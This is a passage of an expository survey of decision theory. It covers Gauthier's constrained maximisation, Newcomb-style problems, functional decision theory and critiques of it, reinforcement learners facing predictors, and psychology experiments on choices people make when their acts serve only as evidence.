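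- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.
- r is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population is a constrained maximiser.

In all other encounters both people defect and get u′. The expected results are therefore

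```
U(constrained)     = u′ + r × p × (u″ − u′) − (1 − r) × q × u′
U(straightforward) = u′ + r × q × (1 − u′)
```

A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ whenever she and another of her kind recognise each other, and loses u′ whenever someone exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ from each person he exploits. Constraint pays if the first sum is larger, which after rearrangement means

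```
p/q  >  (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′)  +  (1 − r)u′ / [r(u″ − u′)]
```

Suppose that u″ is 2/3, u′ is 1/3, and half the population are constrained maximisers. The first term on the right is (2/3)/(1/3), or 2. The second is (1/2 × 1/3)/(1/2 × 1/3), or 1. So p must be more than three times q. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.15, constrained maximising is worth about 0.41 and straightforward maximising about 0.38.

The threshold depends heavily on how common constrained maximisers are. With the same payoffs, it simplifies to 1 + 1/r.

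| Share of constrained maximisers, r | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

If p/q is 4, constraint is advantageous only when constrained maximisers make up more than a third of the population. With fewer of them, someone who became constrained on her own would be worse off. Gauthier's condition therefore shows that people have reason to be constrained maximisers if they can read one another well enough and enough others are already constrained, but not that everyone has such a reason.

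### Weak points in the argument

Koons points out that Gauthier assumes people can alter how they make decisions. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) objects that Gauthier never specifies how agents would constrain their own later choices. This omission matters less when we only ask which disposition is better to have, since someone might acquire it through upbringing.

Mintoff questions Gauthier's consistency. Gauthier treats the decision to cooperate as strategic, but when he compares dispositions he takes everyone else's as fixed. If people choose their dispositions by reasoning about one another, r isn't a given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, reaches a similar conclusion after improving Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation. On Franssen's view, Gauthier's argument arguably applies only to a single agent who enters a population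 of simple rule-followers.

There is also a gap in the definition of a constrained maximiser. Suppose two of them meet, and each will cooperate if she expects the other to. Even if each can see the other's disposition perfectly, they may not cooperate, because neither may have a reason to expect the other to. Mintoff considers defining constrained maximisers as people who cooperate with constrained maximisers, but rejects this as circular. Richmond Campbell suggested asking instead whether someone would cooperate if the other person already had. The hitchhiker is in that position because the driver moves first, so her disposition to pay is easier to define than Gauthier's constrained maximisation. The driver only needs to find out whether she would pay after getting the ride.

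### From the disposition to the act

Even if a disposition to constraint benefits the person who has it, Gauthier still has to show that a constrained act is rational. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) quotes Gauthier's rule that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as the choices she would make with any other disposition. Gauthier adds that if a disposition is rational, acting on it is rational too.

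Parfit attacked this last step with cases of *rational irrationality*. In one, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. He then tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should go ahead and kill them. Threats and torture are now useless, and the robber has no reason to carry them out. What the man does under the drug's influence is still irrational, even though he had good reason to put himself in that state.

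A defender of Gauthier can reply that the drug makes the man behave randomly and does not give him a policy. Chappell's post on the forum LessWrong, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, adapts another of Parfit's stories, and the reply doesn't apply to this one. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines Tom's shoes, so Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that gives him an equally visible disposition to ignore threats whatever the consequences, and Tom leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and makes the threat again. Joe ignores it, and they both die.

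Joe's disposition may have been good, because it saved him from shining shoes every day at a small risk of an accident like this. But when Tom makes his last threat, Joe can save his life by shining shoes. Chappell concludes that a disposition can be desirable without making it rational to act on it.

Joe would have been even better off with a disposition to ignore threats except when Tom makes one by mistake. But if Tom knew about that exception, he could pretend to have a glitch. Joe's disposition to ignore all threats deters Tom only because Joe would act on it even when doing so is disastrous. The stakes are smaller for the hitchhiker, but the driver likewise rescues her only because she would pay even when paying no longer does her any good.

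Gauthier later gave up part of his claim. According to Greene, Gauthier held in 1993 that it is rational to follow an earlier plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed yourself to it. Applied to the stories, this revised rule gives different answers for promises and threats:

| Case | Result of following through | Result if she or he had never been committed | Follow through? |
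|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Alive, $100 poorer | Left in the desert | Yes |
| Toxin | $1 million and a day's illness | Nothing | Yes |
| Joe ignores the threat | Dead | Shining shoes | No |

More people would probably agree with these answers than with those of the original rule. However, the revised rule would leave Joe unprotected, because Tom could foresee that Joe would give in to the threat. Greene therefore counts the change as a loss. The revised rule also doesn't answer a causal theorist, who will ask why the hitchhiker should compare paying with being left in the desert when her actual alternative is to stay at home and keep the money.

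In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's theory. He argues that traditional appeals to intuition give us no strong reason to prefer either his version or CDT. He suggests asking instead which theory better serves the purpose for which people actually use the notion of rationality, and he thinks his does. The proposal is useful, but we use the notion for more than one purpose. When we bring up a child or decide whom to trust, we want to know which dispositions are good. But someone standing at her own front door with $100 in her hand needs to decide what to do next, and CDT answers that question more directly.

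Any theory of this kind also has to specify a time from which to compare dispositions. The disposition to take one box is better if we compare them before the predictor's examination, but the disposition to take two is better if we compare them afterwards. Greene notes that Gauthier's proposal doesn't specify this time.

### Why two-boxers aren't rich

One-boxers have an obvious reply to anyone who calls their choice irrational, which is that they leave with $1 million while two-boxers leave with $1,000. If decision theory is about getting what you want, this difference looks like strong evidence against CDT.

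Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, answered that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem because the predictor rewards irrationality. By the time two-boxers choose, there is usually no million for them to take.

Greene thinks this reply needs careful wording. The predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. If it paid people for being irrational as such, it would also pay someone who took both boxes because of a silly argument. Greene therefore takes Gibbard, Harper and Lewis to mean only that the predictor rewards a choice that happens to be irrational. He advises causal theorists to accept that rational agents end up poorer in this problem, and not to blame the predictor.

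Ian Wells and Adam Bales offer causal theorists a different answer: the two groups did not have equal opportunities. Most one-boxers could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers could choose between nothing and $1,000. Comparing the groups' final wealth is therefore like judging two investors by their bank balances when one inherited a fortune. Whichever choice they faced, the one-boxers took the smaller sum and the two-boxers took the larger.

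One-boxers can reply that the participant didn't inherit her good opportunity. She had it because of what the predictor found when it looked for signs of how she would choose. This reply is convincing if the predictor studied her reasoning, but if it used only her height, the full box really is like an inheritance. Even if the predictor filled the box because of her reasoning, both sides can agree that she is rich because of the disposition it found. Her wealth shows that it was good to be a one-boxer when the predictor examined her, but it doesn't show that leaving the last $1,000 was a good choice.

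The retort also causes trouble for EDT. In the *transparent* version of Newcomb's problem, the participant sees what is in both boxes before she chooses. If she sees the million, taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000, and her choice can't be evidence about contents she already knows. EDT and CDT both tell her to take both, so an accurate predictor will usually have left the million out. People who would leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million usually find the million there, and they can ask followers of both theories why they aren't rich. Greene reports that Arntzenius calls people who take one box in this version "insane". But this version has the same structure as the hitchhiker's problem, and many people think the hitchhiker should pay.

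### Judging a theory by its success

Greene wants to make the retort into a general method. He starts from the philosopher Christopher Meacham's principle that if we expect users of one decision theory to be generally richer than users of another, we have some reason to favour the first. To apply it, he treats a decision problem as an imaginary experiment. Just as researchers in a drug trial vary the treatment and measure its effect on a disease, we can vary one thing about an agent and work out its effect on her average payoff.

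This only works if the experiment is fair. Greene's agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time and ability to think, so false beliefs or slow calculation don't affect the result. Agents must also not be rewarded or punished merely for following a particular theory. We would learn nothing about CDT from a demon who tortures everyone who follows it, just as we would learn nothing about a flu medicine by poisoning the patients who get it. Commenters on Chappell's post make a similar point about a demon who punishes people for being rational. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor responds only to the choice it expects.

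On Greene's account, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what the experiment should vary. If it varies only the act and keeps the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always adds $1,000. If it varies the theory an agent follows before the prediction is made, agents with a one-boxing theory usually get the $1 million. Greene analyzes several other problems the same way.

| Problem | Best result when the act varies | Best result when the theory varies |
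|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box |
| Transparent version | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Smoke |
| Death in Damascus, one city more pleasant | No stable answer | Go to the more pleasant city |
| Death in Damascus, coin for $1 | Unclear | Pay for the coin |

The right-hand column is attractive because it combines one-boxing with smoking. Many people favour this combination, but neither standard CDT nor standard EDT recommends it. The column gets this result because an agent's theory can influence a forecast but, by stipulation, not who has the lesion. Sjölander's comparison of average payoffs under different theories works in much the same way.

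But we can't tell from the experiments which column to use. Greene's reason for varying the theory is that abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all stop people from reaching their goals, and it would be odd if their rationality were a further obstacle. Causal theorists can answer that the obstacle is the empty box, not the person's rationality. They can also accept every result in the right-hand column as a guide to which theory to teach, while using the left-hand column to judge what someone should do once the predictor has acted. Greene has shown that one-boxing can be justified entirely by its causes and effects, but only for someone who already thinks we should assess theories rather than acts.

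Greene finds support in Schelling's work on coordination for looking at results first. Two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. The standard answer is to pick at random, which succeeds half the time. In practice a large majority name "heads", and if 85 per cent do, two people match about 75 per cent of the time. Schelling concluded that a rule that works better than chance is a rational rule, however people justify it. But naming "heads" is also the best act for anyone who expects others to name it. The example supports learning from success, but it doesn't involve an act that makes the agent worse off at the time she does it.

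### When to judge the plan

A theory that assesses plans or dispositions must also specify when they affect which act is rational. Under McClennen's *resolute choice*, an agent who sees that a plan is best resolves to follow it and later acts on that resolution. As Greene describes it, a resolute hitchhiker would resolve in the desert to pay, and would then pay. But someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem after the prediction has made no resolution, so on McClennen's theory she should take both boxes.

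Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* tells agents to follow the strategy they would have chosen at the start, using the credences they had before any evidence, even if they never actually resolved to follow it. The theory should therefore cover people who didn't expect to face a predictor. Greene objects that the theory becomes hard to apply if we evaluate strategies by what they cause, as we must if it is to permit smoking in the lesion case.

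Suppose the predictor makes its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. A strategy of taking one box can influence the forecast only if the agent adopts it before then. Without any evidence, she doesn't know the date. Let c be her credence that it is earlier than the forecast, and assume that the predictor is almost perfect. The one-boxing strategy then gains her $999,000 with probability c and loses her $1,000 otherwise, so it is better only if c is above 0.001. It is hard to see how someone with no evidence could have a definite credence about the date. It also seems wrong for her choice to depend on such a credence, since the same money is at stake and the predictor is equally accurate whatever the date.

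Greene's own method has a similar limit. He accepts that if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, her decision theory could not have caused it. An experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, such as her genes or her designer, rather than her rationality. Someone who finds one-boxing sensible may not think it should matter when the agent was born. Greene suggests that functional decision theory might avoid the difficulty, because it is based on what follows from the output of an agent's decision procedure, regardless of when she could have adopted that procedure.

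## Choosing the decision procedure that is predicted

An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results wherever anyone runs or models that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out the theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. They wanted a single rule that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem.

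Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to explain what they call *subjunctive dependence*. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but they match because they compute the same function. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, since one could have been green without any change in the other. On this view, a good predictor's model of the agent is something like a second calculator, computing an answer to the same question she will later answer.

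### From the output to the act

An agent who follows FDT reasons in four steps:

1. She treats her decision as the output that her procedure gives for her beliefs, her desires and what she has observed.
2. She takes each possible output in turn and supposes that the procedure gives it.
3. She works out what would follow, both in her own behaviour and in every copy, model or forecast that depends on the procedure. She leaves everything else as it was.
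4. She acts on the output with the best expected result.

The difference from EDT and CDT is easiest to see on a diagram of Newcomb's problem.

```
        output of the procedure
           |               |
           v               v
        forecast          act
           |               |
           v               |
       opaque box          |
           |               |
           +--> payout <---+
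```

Evidential decision theory conditions on the act, which is evidence about the procedure's output and therefore about the forecast. Causal decision theory intervenes on the act, so the forecast stays the same. Functional decision theory intervenes on the procedure's output, which changes both the forecast and the act.

```
EDT:  expected payout given act = a
CDT:  expected payout given do(act = a)
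FDT:  expected payout given do(output = a)
```

Yudkowsky and Soares use a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. FDT then values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, as EDT does. In the lesion problem, FDT agrees with CDT that the agent should smoke. The lesion doesn't depend on the procedure's output, so supposing a different output doesn't change the chance of cancer.

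They also think the lesion problem is a poor test, even though FDT does well in it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. Newcomb's problem isn't a clear test of EDT either. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis that EDT recommends managing the news, but they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this and point out that FDT gives the same advice as EDT there.

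### The XOR blackmail letter

*XOR blackmail*, a case that Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015, separates FDT from EDT more clearly. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if she received a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and would pay, or she has termites and would not pay. The letter explains this rule. "XOR" is short for the logician's "exclusive or", which means "one or the other but not both".

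Suppose that the predictor never errs, and that 10 of 1,000 houses have termites.

| Policy on receiving the letter | The 10 houses with termites | The 990 houses without | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, $1,000,000 lost on each | Letter, $1,000 paid by each | $10,990,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, $1,000,000 lost on each | No letter, nothing lost | $10,000,000 |

Homeowners who would pay lose an average of $10,990, and those who would refuse lose $10,000. The policy changes only who receives a letter, not how many houses are infested.

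A follower of EDT pays because, given the letter, she can be certain that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses. She therefore expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1 million if she refuses. The tickle defence doesn't change this, because the letter guarantees the link between paying and having no termites however well she knows her own motives.

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay, but for different reasons. A follower of CDT supposes that paying would make her $1,000 poorer without changing whether she received the letter or has termites. A follower of FDT supposes that if her procedure recommended paying, the predictor would have foreseen it, which would change when she gets letters but not whether she has termites. *Cheating Death in Damascus* subtracts $1,000 from the payer's outcome even when she has termites, although she would then receive no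 letter. If t is the chance of termites, paying costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − t) on average, so refusing is still better.

Among people who receive the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1 million, but only because the predictor writes to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones. An evidentialist can cite this difference as a reason to pay, much as one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich. FDT accepts the comparison in Newcomb's problem because the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure. It rejects the comparison here because whether a house has termites does not depend on that procedure.

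### Choosing after seeing the million

When the boxes are transparent, FDT recommends a different choice from both of the other theories. In a version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the agent takes both boxes whenever the million is missing.

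| Output on seeing the million | Forecast right (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Full, gets $1,000,000 | Empty, gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | Empty, gets $1,000 | Full, gets $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000, even when the agent can see the million. This seems strange because we expect her to use what she sees to rule out the cases where the box is empty. She would do so under EDT or CDT before comparing the acts. Under FDT, she uses the observation only to identify which output she is choosing, namely her response to a full box, and then evaluates that response across all the cases the predictor might have produced. In the form of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, she chooses a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation.

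They offer three arguments for this. Followers of EDT and CDT would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they knew about the problem in advance, so it should also be rational to act as if they had. Followers of EDT would also pay to avoid seeing the box. If the predictor foresees what they do blindfolded, their expected payoff under EDT is $990,000 with a blindfold and $11,000 without one, so they should pay up to $979,000 for it. Finally, people who follow FDT usually find the million.

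Causal theorists have already answered the first argument by distinguishing a good disposition from a rational act. The second argument, about information, is more damaging to EDT, which also had trouble with free information about the predictor's categories. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on the third argument and say that it gives the other two their force. So they still have to show that someone who already knows what the predictor did should go by average results over everything it might have done.

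### How much the forecast must share with the procedure

FDT gives this advice only when the forecast depends on the output of the agent's procedure. Let d be the increase in the probability of a one-box forecast if we suppose the output is one box instead of both. With the standard prizes and an opaque box, FDT recommends one box when d is above 0.001. The threshold is the same for Δ, Sjölander's measure of how forecasts would change if people followed a different theory. Like Δ, d can be zero even when the act is strong evidence about the forecast.

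With a full simulation, d is large. If the simulation gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time whichever output we suppose, d is 0.98. But the predictor doesn't have to run a copy of the procedure. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares hold that even Death's appointment book depends on the traveller's procedure if the book is a reliable guide to where she will be. They add that this dependence has nothing to do with timing, so someone could have written the book before she was born.

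At the other extreme, they imagine that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this will take both boxes, because her eyes would be blue whatever her procedure recommended. Similarly, a predictor that uses only nationality could be right 80 per cent of the time, as with groups A and B earlier, and d would still be zero.

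Even a forecast based on nationality could depend indirectly on the procedure, because some of the people the predictor studied might have followed FDT. If they did, supposing that FDT had a different output means supposing that they also chose differently, which might have changed the majority choice in the predictor's sample. An agent couldn't be sure that d is zero without knowing how many of her compatriots reason as she does.

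A psychological profile falls between these cases. Suppose the predictor asks participants what they think of dominance arguments. Their answers come partly from the habits of reasoning that will later produce their choice, so if their decision procedure had a different output, they might have answered differently. But someone can answer a questionnaire hastily and reach the opposite conclusion after working through the problem for an hour.

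FDT may recommend one box even if the prediction depends only weakly on the participant's reasoning. If the predictor studied a participant's reasoning in one case out of 100, with 90 per cent accuracy, and used birthplace in the rest, d would be about 0.008, and FDT would recommend one box. If the predictor used birthplace in every case, FDT would recommend both boxes, although the predictor's record might look almost the same. The philosopher William MacAskill has criticised FDT for changing its recommendation so sharply between similar predictors.

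A defender can answer that d changes gradually, and so does the expected gain from one-boxing. Only the recommendation flips, as EDT's does when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005. This makes the flip less puzzling, but EDT's threshold uses a frequency that an observer can record, while nobody has a general way to measure d for a questionnaire. Levinstein and Soares admit that FDT needs a theory of when two different procedures are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, and that they do not have one.

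### Accepting a known loss

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he rejects the theory (FDT). In his main example, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay her $1, and you are certain you will never face such a choice again. Under FDT, you should refuse if she is good enough at predicting who would pay, because people who would refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, since you can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

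The smaller the demand is relative to the threatened damage, the more reliable the blackmailer must be for refusing to be the better policy. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens $1 million in damage. She blackmails everyone she expects to pay, but sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. If she makes this mistake with 0.09 per cent of refusers, refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. The break-even error rate is 0.1 per cent, but it would be one in a million if she demanded $1 and threatened the same damage.

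A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that FDT does pay a fallible blackmailer if her demand is small enough. Schwarz agrees that the answer depends on her error rate, but replies that FDT will still recommend refusing a sufficiently reliable blackmailer. The rare refuser who is threatened anyway then loses $1 million to save $1. Defenders of FDT accept this loss because the policy keeps nearly everyone else from being threatened, but that seems unlikely to persuade someone who has already received the threat.

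One reply, from the forum LessWrong, is that the person holding the letter may not be real. The blackmailer had to work out what you would do if she threatened you, so you could be the hypothetical person in her reasoning. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The reply would be stronger if the blackmailer ran a conscious simulation of you, as in the argument that you might be the copy. But she may only have read your letters and talked to your friends, in which case there is no simulated person you could be.

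The discussion under Schwarz's post also includes a small-scale version of transparent boxes. Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and later asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying him, she worked out what FDT would tell him to do when she asked. If the answer had been to keep the money, she would have paid him only $10. FDT tells Fred to return the $9, even though he already has the $20, because he ends up with $11 if FDT says to return it and would have had only $10 if FDT said to keep it. Many people who would leave $1,000 beside a million would probably keep the $9. Taking everything doesn't seem greedy when the sums are this small.

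Schwarz also denies that we need a new decision theory to resist threats. A follower of CDT who would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit to her will refuse to pay, so a sensible blackmailer won't threaten him. If Schwarz were designing an agent for the world we live in, he would give it CDT and some concern for other people. This could work well against blackmail, but it changes what the agent wants. Yudkowsky and Soares are asking how an agent should pursue the aims it already has, even if these are entirely selfish.

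His case against FDT's claim to better results is called *Procreation*. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He would still rather live miserably than not exist, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he might never have been born. To put numbers on this, suppose that a miserable life is worth 50 to him, a childless one 60, and not existing 0. If c is the chance that his father's choice depended on the same output, FDT compares

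```
have a child:  50
have none:     60 × (1 − c)
```

and recommends having a child whenever c is above 1/6. Under CDT he would remain childless, since he already exists.

Commenters reply that the story is inconsistent, because the father's choice could match the man's only if the father's existence had depended on his own father's choice in the same way, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answers that the man needs only some reason to believe his father was in the same position, not certainty. Another commenter says the comparison is unfair because it gives followers of FDT worse options than followers of CDT. Causal theorists can make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, where followers of CDT usually face an empty box.

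Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT gets better results to "fair" problems, where agents have accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on what they do in the problem itself. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. In one of their examples, a judge keeps a copy of a follower of FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The judge responds only to acts, but followers of FDT always lose. Schwarz replies that causal theorists would define fairness differently, because they think the contents of the opaque box are outside the agent's control. He also says that nobody has a neutral definition under which FDT always does best.

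### Supposing that a procedure gave another answer

Step 2 of FDT also raises a logical problem. A fixed procedure can give only one output for a given input. If FDT recommends one box in Newcomb's problem, then supposing that it recommends two is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement. By that rule, if FDT had recommended both boxes, the opaque box would have been empty and would also have held a million dollars.

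Even with a less permissive logic, we would need to know how much else to change when we suppose that FDT gives a different output in one problem. Schwarz asks whether its outputs in other problems stay the same. If they don't, FDT might recommend an act in one situation because of the benefits of doing something else in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that FDT's main disadvantage compared with CDT is that it lacks an account of such suppositions. They regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though, for all they know, that supposition is a contradiction. People also manage to think about how others would have predicted them if they had decided differently. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula assumes that someone has supplied a diagram of what depends on the procedure. They think that how to discover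 such a diagram from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

The comparison with mathematicians helps while an agent is deliberating, since she doesn't yet know what her procedure will output. It helps less once she has finished and knows that FDT recommends one box. To explain why one box was better, she must still be able to say what would have happened if FDT had recommended two.

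Schwarz suggests that the agent make a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes here." This is possible, since such agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines deciding by a different procedure. They objected that she would also have to imagine predictors responding to that procedure, so she would still need to know how their forecasts would change. They are right, but she would at least be imagining a situation that could exist.

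They also argue that CDT has the same problem, because imagining a different act with the forecast held fixed is like imagining a calculator showing 3159 while the sum remains 7336. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist can also imagine the procedure giving a different output and the predictor getting it wrong, which is possible if the predictor sometimes errs.

FDT's advice about ordinary cases also depends on the diagram, which FDT gives no method for drawing. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares discuss Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. They assume that what makes someone a psychopath is how their decision procedure responds to situations like this. With the earlier numbers, an output of "press" would make Paul 95 per cent likely to be a psychopath, so pressing is worth −85 and he should refrain. But they also allow a diagram in which psychopathy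 is a condition that sometimes bypasses his reasoning. If he starts out 5 per cent confident that he has the condition, pressing is worth 5 whenever his reasoning is in control, and FDT recommends it.

### Learning from rewards when the policy is predicted

The agents considered so far know how the predictor works. *Reinforcement learning* trains a computer program by having it try different acts and adjust its behaviour according to the rewards. Value-based learners estimate the average reward from each act and move towards the act with the highest estimate. James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied what such learners do when rewards can depend on their policy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose each act.

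In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) summarise their 2021 result that value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, and may never settle on the best one. A policy is ratifiable here if it uses only acts with the highest average reward when the environment responds to that policy.

A repeated version of Newcomb's problem shows why. Suppose the visible box holds $1 and the opaque box may hold $10. The predictor can read the learner's probability p of taking one box, but can't foresee what the learner will do in a particular round. If its accuracy is 0.9, it forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.8p + 0.1.

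| Probability p of taking one box | Chance that the $10 is there | Average from one box | Average from both | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | $9.00 | $10.00 | $9.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 | $5.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | $1.40 | $2.40 | $2.35 |
| 0 | 0.1 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Whatever the learner's current policy is, it earns $1 more in a round by taking both boxes than by taking one. It therefore takes both more often, and its overall average falls from $5.50 towards $2. Always taking one box would average $9, but a learner that still occasionally tries both will find that doing so pays more, and will move away from always taking one.

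This learner ends up acting as CDT recommends because the predictor sees only its policy. If the predictor could foresee each choice with 90 per cent accuracy, taking one box would earn an average of $9 and taking both would earn $2, so the same learning rule would favour one box, as EDT does. To predict what a value-based learner will do, we therefore need to know whether the predictor can foresee its individual choices or only how often it makes each one.

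Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies instead. Their method comes from *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how to make decisions when an agent is too uncertain to assign a probability to every possibility. The agent considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy whose worst outcome across them is best.

They tested it on Newcomb's problem with the same prizes of $1 and $10, and a predictor that reads the policy. If α is the predictor's accuracy, a policy's average reward is

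```
10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)
```

The expected reward rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls with p when α is below it. At exactly 0.55, every policy does equally well. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the simulated agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when α was below it, earning the best available reward in each case.

The experiment shows that the program can choose a policy correctly, but not that it can discover that someone is predicting it. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule connecting its policy to the forecast, and they note that it had nothing left to learn. Given this information, an ordinary average over policies would lead to the same choices, so the worst-case rule does not seem to have affected the result. They also claim that their agent outperforms agents that follow classical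 decision theories, but they report no trials of CDT or EDT agents on this problem, and they accept that EDT would also take one box. A learner in a real environment would first have to work out from its rewards that they depend on its policy. This is the practical form of a question that FDT leaves open, which is how to draw the diagram.

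## How people choose when told they are predicted

Philosophers usually test decision theories against their own judgements about imaginary cases. Psychologists have instead put people in situations where an act is a sign of something good but doesn't cause it, and recorded what they chose.

### Cold water and healthy hearts

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 students to hold a forearm in circulating cold water, once before physical exercise and once after it. The students thought they had joined a study of athletics (PsyBlog, *Self-Deception In Psychology*, 2023). Before the second trial, the experimenters told them that people have one of two types of heart, and that the better type is associated with a long life. They told one group that people with the better type tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and told the other group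 the opposite. In both groups, tolerance changed in the direction that indicated a long life.

This has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem. Heart type supposedly affects both cold tolerance and lifespan, but keeping an arm in cold water doesn't change anyone's heart. CDT therefore gives a student no reason to endure extra pain, while EDT gives one if enduring it is evidence of a good heart. Exercise alone might change how people react to cold, but it can't explain why the two groups changed in opposite directions.

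Most of the students denied trying to change their result. According to the Stanford University News Service, the few who admitted trying were less confident in the diagnosis. We would expect this from the tickle defence, because someone who knows she is holding on to get a good result can't treat that result as a sign of a healthy heart. Tversky thought people had to hide the attempt from themselves to get any comfort from it. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) proposed that people can do this when a situation is imprecise enough for them to regard their own intervention as a mere observation. They tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task.

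The students may have been more honest than this suggests. A student who assumed she was healthy, and had just heard that healthy people tolerate cold well, may really have found the water easier to bear. Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment avoids this problem. They gave 315 students one of two theories about which voters decide an election. A student's vote had the same effect on the result under both theories, but only one theory let her see it as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. More students said they would vote after reading that theory. But they only had to say they would vote, which is easier than keeping an arm in cold water.

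The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy doesn't consider such behaviour irrational. He compares it to that of Calvinists, who believed that God had already chosen whom to save but still did good works as a sign that they were among the chosen.

### A program that didn't exist

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, gave people a problem much closer to Newcomb's. After 40 participants had answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas on a computer, the experimenters told them that a program from MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their next choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held 250 points if the program had predicted that they would take only Box B. The participants also read that 92 per cent of earlier participants who took only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17 per cent of those who took both boxes.

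With these figures, EDT values taking one box at 230 points and taking both at 62.5. In the experiment, 65 per cent took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as if they could influence something although they don't believe they can. Shafir and Tversky had also found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know what the other player did, but defect once they know, whether the other player cooperated or defected. Not knowing what is in the box might similarly lead some people to take only one.

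Ahmed denies that this was a genuine Newcomb problem. He suspects the participants thought the program had detected their initial inclinations. If so, the tickle defence applies, and EDT would have recommended both boxes. Neal accepts the argument but sees little reason to think the participants believed this about the program.

Neal objects that no such program existed and that only about a dollar was at stake, so participants had little reason to question the claimed accuracy or to think for long. The session took about 40 minutes. We also don't know whether participants thought the program's record applied to them. These are good reasons not to treat the 65 per cent as a considered judgement on Newcomb's problem, but participants still had to decide whether to act on a correlation they seem to have believed.

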